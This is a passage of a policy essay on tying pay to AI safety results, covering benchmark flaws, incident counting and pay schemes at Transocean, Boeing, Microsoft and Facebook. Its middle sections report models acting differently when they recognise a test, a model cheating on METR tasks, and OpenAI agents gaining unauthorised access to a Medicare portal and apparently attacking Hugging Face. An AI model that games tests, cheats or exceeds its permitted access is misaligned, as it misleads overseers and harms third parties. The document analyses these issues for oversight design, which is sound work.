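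An alignment goal due on October 1 is harder to grade. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave, and to attack its own arguments that its models are safe. It retired the goal on October 19. It had attacked the arguments less extensively than it intended, and it no longer ran the data check routinely because the check had found nothing that other reviews were missing. Dropping a check that adds nothing seems sensible, but a bonus tied to the goal would have rewarded staff for continuing it. However, a company that sets and grades its own goals can always retire one instead of recording a failure.

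Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the goals in Anthropic's Roadmap are public goals and not commitments. That may be fine for planning, but if pay depended on the goals, someone other than the company would need to grade each one on its due date, using its original wording. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could plausibly do this, because its trustees receive the unredacted Roadmap and their own pay can't depend on the company's profits.

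### Safety scores that measure ability

Test results seem closer to what the public cares about than budgets or deadlines are. Developers usually get them from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety.

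The study first combined the results of 12 ordinary ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to look less safe. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent.

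| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | People like its answers | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't rely on social stereotypes | −37.3% |
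| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. If a safety team earned a bonus for a higher TruthfulQA score, it would probably get one whenever its colleagues trained a bigger model. If the bonus were based on WMDP, the team could instead lose it when colleagues made the model more knowledgeable.

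A company could try to subtract the effect of capability from a model's safety score. Suppose its last model scored 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 72, but other models as capable as the new one typically score 70. The safety team would then get credit for 2 points instead of 12. Ren and colleagues are sceptical of relying on this kind of adjustment, because researchers have tended to drop such practices in later work. They prefer measures designed to separate safety from capability.

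Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose model A is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, while model B is always 80 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is not. The Brier score, for which lower is better, can be written as

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

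This gives A a score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and B a score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. B does better because it is right more often, even though it is less well calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term alone. A team with a target for the Brier score could meet it without improving calibration.

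### What later studies found

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. The benchmark designers may have meant different things by words such as "bias". The accuracy version of BBQ, often the only bias test that developers report for a new commercial model, produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

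Some safety properties seem separable from capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a finding that honesty scores on the MASK benchmark do not correlate with general capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last on one measure from R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. The low rank arose because the model recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. A team that could choose its own benchmark could therefore present this model as the best or the worst of the 18.

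AgentHarm's main score also doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so some of Llama's apparent safety may have been incompetence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, might be judged safer than GPT-5 because it can't design a weapon.

R-Judge also illustrates why a pay target for better monitors, which are AI systems that watch agents and flag dangerous actions, needs to limit false alarms as well as reward detection. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to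 some extent. The model best at clearing harmless records, o3-mini, scored only 0.70.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one test and one example of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same year, Anthropic reported that in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. In early 2026, the evaluation firm Apollo Research saw this so often in Claude Opus 4.6 that the firm doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

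Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but 1 percent of the time in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 13 percent of a team's tests, the team will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8.8 percent. If it recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls to 1.9 percent, while the rate in real use remains 10 percent. The team could earn a bonus for this improvement by making its tests more artificial or by reusing old ones that the model had seen in training.

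A developer should therefore record how often a model seems to recognise each test as a test. But it shouldn't pay anyone to reduce that number, because the easiest way might be to train the model not to mention that it may be in a test.

### Who chooses the scoring rule?

Even an outside evaluator's result can depend on a single scoring decision. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

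A task on which the model cheated can reasonably be counted as a failure or a success. A customer who wants honest work should count it as a failure. Someone worried about what a model could do by any means might count it as a success, at least if the same trick would work outside the test. But if a team's bonus depended on the model staying below 40 hours, whoever chose the rule for counting cheated tasks would also decide whether the team was paid. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result should choose the rule before testing begins, and the company should still publish the results under both rules.

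### Counting incidents

Counting what goes wrong in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but a company can count only the incidents it notices. Suppose its AI agents break into other organisations' systems 10 times in a year and it notices 3 of the break-ins. The next year it halves the number of break-ins to 5, but it has also improved its monitoring and notices 4 of them. The company has become safer, but its recorded incidents have risen from 3 to 4, so a bonus for reducing them would pay nothing.

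In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI disclosed this in September. If its security staff's bonuses had depended on a target of no unauthorised access that quarter, whoever found the intrusion could have cost the whole team its bonuses. If nobody had looked, the quarter would have counted as a success. The problem is worse for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because an employee's report may be the only evidence of one.

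Under a target for speed, an incident doesn't count as a failure in itself, and staff can still earn the bonus by detecting, stopping and reporting it quickly. But the result depends on when timing begins. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, so a company that takes six months to notice a break-in could still report it on time.

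Detection time is better measured from the start of the incident, which companies can often establish from logs. By that measure, OpenAI took nine days to find that its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face. But an incident that nobody has found yet can't affect this year's average, so a company should defer part of the bonus.

Staff can game speed targets too. They might delay calling something an incident until they have almost finished investigating it, or send a report so quickly that it is wrong. A developer could require a short preliminary report within two days and let staff correct it later without penalty. An employee on duty can fairly be held responsible for passing on an alert within an hour, and a response team for stopping the agent. Only the company can be held responsible for how soon it tells the public, because its lawyers and executives may have to approve the announcement.

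### Grading the whole company

Outsiders have also suggested ways to grade a developer's safety work. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria for judging policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, each graded from A to F. They list 21 indicators, one of which is whether the people who carry out the policy have incentives to comply with it. They suggest combining rewards and recognition with disciplinary action and financial consequences.

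The rubric's indicator on incentives is useful because it treats them as part of whether a company will keep its promises, but it does not specify which incentives would work. A developer might get credit for paying evaluators to finish their tests on time, even if this led them to stop searching for unexpected dangers. Two other indicators would catch some of this. One covers whether separate people oversee the work, and the other covers whether the staff who do it are protected from interference by people with competing interests, such as the product team.

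A board could tie the chief executive's bonus to an outside grade. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The executive can't easily sway the reviewers directly but can improve what they rely on, which is public material and a company survey. One indicator is whether the company engaged with that survey. The reviewers also choose their own weights, so a company's grade could change just because the panel's membership changed.

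An outside grade is therefore a poor basis for a pay formula, but it is a good reason for a board to ask questions. For example, the reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and directors could ask why the company hasn't.

### Targets that could carry money

Some of these targets could reasonably affect executives' pay. Executives decide whether a safety team gets its promised computing power and whether urgent security work has enough staff, and an auditor can check both. Executives could also lose pay if the company is slow to detect and report serious incidents, provided the delay is measured from when an incident begins.

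A safety team could earn a bonus for routine listed tests, as suggested earlier. A developer could also measure how well the team finds hidden dangers by planting some. It would train a model to have a secret flaw, then give the model to evaluators who don't know what the flaw is. Because the developer knows about the flaw, it would recognize a report of no problems as a failure to find it. Anthropic's retired alignment goal included a similar exercise, which used intentionally misaligned models to test the company's assessment methods.

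Planted flaws work much better for judging teams than individuals. Suppose a team has a 70 percent chance of finding each flaw. With 20 independent flaws, chance will typically move its result up or down by about 10 percentage points. For one evaluator with the same chance of finding each flaw but only five flaws to find, the typical error is about 20 points, so a good year might be very little evidence of skill. Evaluators could also learn what planted flaws look like and neglect other kinds. Outsiders should design new flaws each year, and the bonus for finding them should be small.

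Benchmark scores, refusal rates and incident counts should inform judgement but not feed into a pay formula. If refusals rise from 90 to 98 percent, the head of safety should find out whether the safeguards improved, the test became easier or the model learned to recognise the test. If recorded incidents double, she should check whether monitoring improved before blaming anyone.

Other experts can judge the open-ended searching that numbers don't measure. Two evaluators from another team could read a colleague's notes, without being told whether she found anything, and assess whether she tried plausible ideas, followed up odd results and was honest about what she hadn't checked. Alaga and colleagues describe a suitable procedure, the Delphi study, in which experts first give grades and reasons separately, then discuss anonymised summaries and may revise their grades. They warn that participants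 may follow the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. Colleagues who expect to review each other might also be generous, so the company should assign reviewers at random.

Retesting a model a year later can also check some of what the reviewers had to take on trust. An evaluator might write that a model can't complete a certain attack today, but has a 30 percent chance of doing so with better tools. The result of one retest would depend too much on luck to justify a bonus, but after several dozen retests her managers would know whether models completed the attacks she had given a 30 percent chance about 30 percent of the time. They could use that record when deciding whom to promote.

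## What happened when other companies paid for safety results?

Oil, aircraft and software companies have all tied pay to safety or security. None tested its scheme in a controlled way, and most changed other things at the same time. But some have disclosed enough about their formulas for outsiders to check what they paid under a scheme when something went badly wrong.

### Transocean's best year

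On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Nine of them worked for Transocean, which owned the rig and was drilling a well for BP. Transocean later told shareholders that, by its own statistics, it had "recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It paid its executives a safety bonus for that year.

A letter from Transocean (2011) shows that the US securities regulator asked for a fuller basis for the claim. The company then explained its bonus formula in an amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A* (2011). Safety determined a quarter of each executive's bonus, with two measures counting equally toward that quarter.

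Companies in many industries use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of deaths, plus injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. Transocean's own measure, the total potential severity rate (TPSR), gave each incident points for how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The managers of the rig involved chose the score, and the company reviewed it.

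| Year | TRIR | TPSR | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

Transocean's recordable incident rate improved every year while deaths rose from two to nine. Its staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable incidents. A death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches, so without the nine deaths the rate would still have been about 0.70.

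The severity measure gave more weight to deaths, but they still had little effect on the total. Transocean's incidents that year added up to 7,133 points. Even if each of the nine deaths added 30 points, they would have made up less than 4 percent of that. At 30 points per death, Transocean could have had another 17 deaths and still met its target. The payout for this measure would not have dropped to zero until almost 70 more people had died.

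The formula would have paid 115 percent of the target for safety. Steven Newman, the chief executive, recommended paying nothing for the recordable rate because of the deaths, and the compensation committee agreed. It still paid in full for the severity measure, so executives received about two-thirds of their target for safety. Newman, whose target bonus was $900,000, received about $150,000 for safety. In February 2011 the committee also raised his salary by $200,000 a year.

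The financial part of the formula reduced executives' bonuses more than the safety part did. Executives received nothing for the half of the bonus that depended on a measure of cash flow, which came to $226 million against a target of $1.05 billion, probably in part because of the disaster.

The committee had been much harsher before. It cancelled the safety part of the bonus in 2008, largely because of deaths, and the whole bonus in 2009, after four deaths in different parts of the world. Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) reports that the committee said it wanted to give executives more reason to avoid fatal accidents. The Deepwater Horizon exploded the next year, in 2010. One disaster isn't enough evidence that cancelling bonuses has no effect. But executives lost the whole bonus after four deaths and only half of the safety part after nine, so they could hardly have predicted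 how much another fatal accident would reduce their pay.

After public criticism, including from the US interior secretary, Newman and four colleagues gave their safety bonuses to a memorial fund for the victims. The bonuses totaled more than $250,000, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *About Those Bonuses* (2011).

In the same month, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. That year, 10.5 percent of the chief executive's bonus depended on safety, and he received most of it, according to EHS Daily Advisor (2015), a trade publication on workplace safety.

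### Why injury rates miss disasters

The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work when it exploded. Lorraine Martin, who runs the US National Safety Council, cites this record as a warning to company boards in *What Directors Get Wrong About Workplace Safety* (Martin, 2026). She adds that the rate of recordable incidents across US workplaces fell from 3.3 to 2.4 per 100 workers between 2013 and 2023, while the rate of preventable deaths rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3 per 100,000.

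A clean record is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. Suppose half the rigs in a fleet have a 1 in 100 chance of a blowout each year, and the other half a 1 in 10,000 chance. A dangerous rig gets through seven years without a blowout 93 percent of the time, and a safe one almost always does. So seven clean years lower the chance that a rig is one of the dangerous ones only from 50 percent to 48 percent.

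Minor injuries happen often enough to measure, but they often have different causes from major accidents. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but they don't stop gas from rising up a well. BP had made this mistake before. After an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had treated low injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control.

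An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted few rude or embarrassing replies and concluded that its model couldn't help someone build a weapon. The two kinds of failure might share a cause, such as weak safeguards, but the company would have to show that they did.

Despite these problems, the recordable rate was the safety measure companies most often named when describing their executives' bonuses, according to EHS Daily Advisor. It is cheap to collect, and US companies have to record these injuries anyway.

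### Rewards for reporting nothing

Paying for a low injury rate can also make the rate less accurate. Suppose a factory pays each of 20 workers $500 if nobody on the team reports an injury for three months. A worker who badly cuts his hand would cost the team $10,000 by reporting it, so he may well prefer to bandage it at home.

For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, looked for evidence that this happens. It found only six relevant studies and described the research as thin. Some of the 50 experts and industry officials it interviewed thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting. Several said this was most likely when the injury was minor or easy to hide and the reward was large, according to Claims Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012).

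The GAO distinguished schemes that pay for low injury rates from those that reward behaviour, such as suggesting a safety improvement. According to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), the GAO estimated from a 2010 survey that 22 percent of US manufacturers paid for low injury rates, 14 percent paid for behaviour, and some did both.

A later review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, contains a clue that people were hiding injuries. It covers a study of farms whose insurance premiums depended on their claims. Total claims fell, but injuries that disabled someone for 30 days or more did not. A real improvement in safety should usually reduce both. Farmers who stopped claiming for small injuries would produce this pattern, because a serious injury is hard to conceal or pay for privately. The review found one other study of economic incentives, at a transport company, where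 they seemed to help. It concluded that there was limited evidence of a small to moderate effect.

At worst, the person who keeps the records commits fraud. A federal jury convicted a former safety manager at Stone & Webster Construction of falsifying injury records at three nuclear plants, according to SHRM, an association for personnel managers. The false records helped the company collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses.

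### Do safety terms in executives' pay reduce injuries?

Some studies of executives are more favourable. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety* found fewer injuries at US companies that linked executives' pay to workplace safety. It also found fewer injuries where executives' wealth rose more with the share price. But injuries were more common where bonuses responded more strongly to company performance, and where executives' equity rewarded them for making the share price more volatile.

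Companies with safety terms in pay might care more about safety, or their staff might report fewer of the injuries that happen. The same study found that when companies had to move to a majority of independent directors, injuries rose and the companies became less likely to put safety terms in pay. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) describes research that found independent boards made workplaces safer, particularly where the company faced more media coverage and a higher risk of lawsuits. Because studies disagree on such a basic question, it would be unwise to rely heavily on one favourable result for safety bonuses.

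The idea that financial pressure hurts people has better support. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Ozel and Caskey, 2017) compared companies that exactly met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with those that missed them or beat them easily. The first group had significantly higher injury rates. They had also given employees more work and cut discretionary spending, which can include maintenance and training. An executive with a safety bonus worth 10 percent of her pay and a profit bonus worth 50 percent faces this pressure every quarter. Shrinking the profit bonus might protect workers more than enlarging the safety bonus would.

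Stock options for ordinary employees may affect safety differently from executives' bonuses. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* found lower injury rates at companies that gave options to staff throughout the business. The researchers think the options helped to keep experienced people and encouraged colleagues to cooperate, and their tests did not suggest that employees were keeping quiet about hazards. But a factory injury hurts both an employee's friends and the company's performance, whereas a dangerous AI model could be very profitable until it harmed strangers. The finding therefore does little to weaken the case for paying evaluators in cash.

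Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied a wider set of social and environmental criteria in executives' pay, including emissions targets and employee satisfaction. Companies that adopted these criteria became more focused on the long term and reduced their emissions. This suggests that executives respond to such terms when a company can measure the result. Emissions occur daily and can be measured, but it is harder to measure progress in preventing a catastrophe that may never happen.

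### Boeing after the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, leaving a hole in the side of the cabin, but nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing since workers removed the panel for a repair at Boeing's factory the previous September.

Before March 2024, financial results decided three-quarters of the bonus in Boeing's plan, and operational goals, including safety and quality, decided the rest. That month, the company raised the operational share to 60 percent for staff in its commercial aircraft division and kept the old split in its defence and services divisions. It limited the operational goals to safety and quality in all three divisions. Staff had to complete training in both to receive a bonus.

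The plan left out many of the people who build the planes, because Boeing's machinists in the Seattle area have a separate bonus under their union contract. They went on strike in September 2024, partly because Boeing had proposed to abolish that bonus, and got it back with a guaranteed minimum payment. The new plan therefore mostly affected managers, engineers and office staff. Starting with them may be sensible, because they decide how fast the factory runs and how many inspectors it has.

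Under Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, Boeing reportedly replaced the divisions' separate scores with a single score for the whole company. A single score makes it harder for one division to earn a bonus by passing its problems to another, but it also gives quality in the aircraft factories less influence on the pay of the people who run them.

Some results since then look good. After the blowout, the US aviation regulator capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 planes a month. In October 2025 it let Boeing build 42, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Boeing also reported a large rise in concerns raised by employees through its internal reporting system in early 2024, which would have counted as a failure under a bonus that rewarded few reports.

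No one can say how much the bonus contributed. The increase in reports began within weeks of the blowout, before Boeing changed the plan. Regulators were also watching the factory, and Boeing had slowed production and replaced its chief executive. Any of these could explain better work, and the cap on production gave Boeing a far larger financial reason to satisfy the regulator than any employee's bonus did.

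### Security at Microsoft

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A government review board concluded in April 2024 that the breach was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The next month, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security.

In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July, one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on security. The compensation committee would assess this with outside advice, without using a set formula.

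Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller bonus for the year that had just ended, because of the company's security failures. The committee paid him $5.2 million in cash instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million, because about $71 million of it was stock, and the following year it was $96.5 million. Similarly, Boeing's previous chief executive, Dave Calhoun, turned down a bonus of about $2.8 million for 2023 but still received pay worth $32.8 million.

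The permanent rule puts less money at stake than the one-off cut did. Even if half of Nadella's bonus depended on individual performance, only a sixth of the bonus would depend on security. On a bonus of $10.7 million, that is about $1.8 million, or roughly 2 percent of his pay for the year.

Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review. Staff have to describe what they have done for security and discuss it with their manager. The company warned them in a memo that neglecting security could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. The review covers the engineer who decides whether to fix an old flaw or finish a new feature, and it doesn't penalise her for finding the flaw. But a manager under pressure to ship the feature may accept a few lines about a training course as sufficient evidence of security work.

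Microsoft has put more work into security. By September 2024, it said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were on the effort, and that it had removed 730,000 unused apps that attackers might have exploited. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in its SharePoint software that an earlier fix hadn't fully closed. None of this shows whether the pay rule worked. Microsoft started its security programme in November 2023, six months before it announced any link to pay, so the rule may not have caused the extra work. Some of its code is also decades old, so one such attack could have happened even if the rule was effective.

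### Facebook's bonus for social progress

In February 2019, Facebook changed how it calculated bonuses for most of its employees. Until then, the part of the bonus tied to company performance had depended on goals such as user growth. Mark Zuckerberg told staff that it would now depend partly on progress on the major social issues facing the internet and the company, such as hate speech and election interference. Facebook did not publish a weight for this goal or a measure of progress.

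Facebook multiplied each employee's target bonus by a company score and an individual performance score. A hypothetical engineer with a $30,000 target would lose $3,000 if the company did badly on social problems and its score fell from 100 to 90 percent. She would gain $7,500 if her manager raised her own score from 100 to 125 percent because her team's feature got people to spend more time on Facebook. She could influence her own score but, as one of more than 35,000 employees, could do almost nothing about the company's.

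Internal documents suggest that Facebook continued to prioritize engagement in important decisions. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a proposed change to how Facebook ranked posts, which staff thought would reduce the spread of false and divisive content. According to an internal note from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to apply the change broadly if it would materially reduce the company's main measure of interaction between users. By then, the bonus criterion had been in place for more than a year.

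Facebook did hire many people to work on these problems, and it adopted the change for some health and political content. The criterion may have helped, but the company was also under heavy pressure from politicians and advertisers. The case is a fairly strong warning about vague company-wide goals. An AI developer that added "progress on safety" to everyone's bonus, but promoted researchers for making models more capable, could expect a similar result.

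Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) develop advanced AI models, so their schemes are the closest precedents for AI safety pay. Each company adopted its scheme after a public scandal. Neither has published enough for an outsider to calculate how much pay an executive would lose for a given failure.

### What AI bonuses reward now

Some companies tie executives' pay to AI, but mostly to using more of it. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by Pat Haggerty of the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reviews about 2,500 proxy statements, the documents in which US public companies report executive pay to shareholders. In the 2026 filings, he found 58 companies, or about 2 percent, that took AI into account. His percentages imply the following numbers.

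| How AI affects pay | Share of the 58 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| As part of a broader goal, such as modernising the business | 60% | 35 |
| As part of judging an executive's own performance | 28% | 16 |
| As a separate AI target | 12% | 7 |

Haggerty says most of the 58 companies reward adopting AI, building skills and transforming the business, but he gives no count for safety or oversight. Of the seven examples he describes, three mention governance, meaning rules and supervision for AI. Two of those combine governance with adoption, so an executive might do well by introducing AI quickly. Only the third comes close to a safety duty, with goals such as writing guidelines for AI use and managing AI's risks. So at least one of the 58 companies rewards something close to AI safety, but seven examples can't show how many others do.

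The targets are mostly about speed and scale. Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric* lists examples from 2025 filings. The chip maker Qorvo gave a 20 percent weight in one award to exploring and deploying AI tools. Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, gave a 10 percent weight to winning business from AI, and the drug developer Recursion gave about 17 percent to leading an AI revolution in its field.

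Salesforce, which sells business software, goes furthest in tying executive pay to AI. Half of one stock option award depends on revenue from AI and data products, and the other half on the number of tasks that AI agents complete on its platform, according to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*. The company reasonably wants to measure real use instead of signed contracts, but an executive paid this way has a reason to object to any safeguard that makes agents stop and ask for permission.

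AI targets have sometimes replaced social ones. Ralph Lauren planned to replace the citizenship and sustainability measures in its 2026 bonus with measures of executives' AI skills. One industrial company in Haggerty's review replaced an environmental and social measure with an AI adoption target weighted at about 5 percent.

Most of these companies use AI but don't build advanced models, so their bonuses affect AI safety only indirectly. They matter to developers because they give customers' executives a financial reason to buy more AI quickly. If a developer delays a model for another month of testing, its customers' executives may have bonuses that depend on the release.

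### What separates the better schemes

Staff can hide a cut hand, a near miss or a strange message in an agent's logs, so employers should not pay them for having none to report. The better schemes reward staff for reporting these things. US workplace regulators have encouraged companies to give modest rewards for suggesting safety improvements or serving on a safety committee, according to SHRM's *Viewpoint*. Martin wants boards to track the share of high-risk situations in which someone has checked that the protections work, and how quickly the company fixes the hazards it finds.

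These measures have their own weakness, because activity is easy to produce. Transocean's 2010 plan paid double the target amount for one goal because 98 percent of the relevant staff had completed training on a new software system. If a company pays staff to fix hazards quickly, they may look for hazards that are quick to fix. An auditor should therefore check whether a sample of the work dealt with the most serious dangers.

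A penalty works better for an event that nobody can hide. Executives can't conceal the loss of a rig, and they control the budget and the schedule. Transocean could have decided in January 2010 that any disaster with several deaths would cancel the whole safety bonus, whatever the injury rate. Executives would have known the penalty in advance, and the committee wouldn't have had to choose one for people it worked with every month. The company could still have let the committee cut bonuses further for dangers the rule didn't cover.

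The rest of an executive's pay matters as much as the safety part. Boeing's 2024 change was more substantial than most because it cut the weight of financial results from 75 to 40 percent in the division that builds its airliners, so managers there had less to gain from rushing. Microsoft's rule applied only to the cash bonus. If it had also covered a third of Nadella's 2024 stock award, almost $24 million would have depended on security.

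## What can pay design not fix?

A company can choose its triggers carefully, separate evaluators' pay from the research division and defer executives' bonuses for a sensible period, and still face problems that a pay scheme can't solve. For example, even the $24 million of stock that Microsoft's security rule left out would be small compared with the damage a dangerous AI model could do.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

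Suppose a model causes $10 billion of damage, and the executive who approved its release has $160,000 of deferred pay. Cancelling all of that pay recovers 0.0016 percent of the damage. If the chance of this happening was 1 in 1,000 when she approved it, her expected penalty was $160.

Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they own too little to pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that such people take too little care when they are liable for any harm they cause, because they ignore the part of the loss they could not pay. They also take up too many dangerous activities and have less reason to buy insurance.

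Shavell found that the problem is smaller when people pay only if they were careless. Suppose the executive has $160,000 in deferred pay, and another month of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The month is worth $5 million to the public but would take extra effort that she values at $2,000. If she loses her deferred pay after any disaster, the testing saves her an expected $80. If she loses it only when she skipped the month, testing removes her risk of losing it, which saves her an expected $160. Both amounts are less than $2,000, so she skips the tests under either rule. To run them, she would need $4 million at stake under the first rule and $2 million under the second.

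The company can solve this by penalising the skipped month without waiting for a disaster. If it has an even chance of finding out, skipping costs her $80,000 on average. It could also attach penalties to near misses, which are more common than disasters. With 50 near misses for every disaster, her expected penalty rises from $160 to $8,000. Staff might then hide near misses, so penalising executives who ignore one would be safer than penalising everyone involved.

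Taking pay from executives who break safety procedures works for dangers that somebody foresaw and wrote a procedure for. An executive who followed every procedure loses nothing when a model fails in a way nobody had imagined, and it would be hard to justify taking her pay.

A developer has more money to lose than its staff, so it has a stronger reason to prevent a $10 billion loss. But some harms could exceed what the developer and its insurers could pay. Anthropic said in its prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the most extreme catastrophe, nobody would be left to cancel bonuses or receive any money.

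### People too rich to miss a bonus

A loss of $160,000, or 8 percent of total wealth, would hurt an evaluator worth $2 million but hardly affect the people with the most influence over Anthropic's releases. Sloan reported in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that the company's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which made each of the seven co-founders worth about $24 billion and Krishna Rao, the finance chief, about $1.1 billion. The last column of the table shows how much each person would have to risk to match the evaluator's 8 percent.

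| Person | Wealth | $160,000 as a share of wealth | 8 percent of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical evaluator | $2 million | 8% | $160,000 |
| Krishna Rao | $1.1 billion | 0.015% | $88 million |
| Each co-founder | $24 billion | 0.0007% | $1.9 billion |

For someone with $100,000 in savings, losing the same share as a co-founder would mean losing 67 cents.

Many early employees are probably rich enough to ignore an ordinary bonus too. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's vested options were worth $50.1 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If those employees held half of that value, they would average about $27 million each, though the prospectus doesn't disclose how the options are divided.

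Ordinary share price movements can also far exceed any penalty. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by November 28 (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Each founder's holding must have lost billions of dollars in those nine days.

Wealth helps safety in one way, because an evaluator with $27 million doesn't depend on her salary and can more easily annoy her manager or resign. The founders' wealth could also reduce the judgment-proof problem. If a founder put $1.9 billion of shares at risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them would be an expected loss of $1.9 million, but he has little financial reason to agree to this.

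### Findings that come too late or change nothing

Pay can give an evaluator a reason to search carefully and report honestly, but it can't give her more time or make executives act on what she finds.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. People familiar with the project told the *Journal* that further analysis after the release found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

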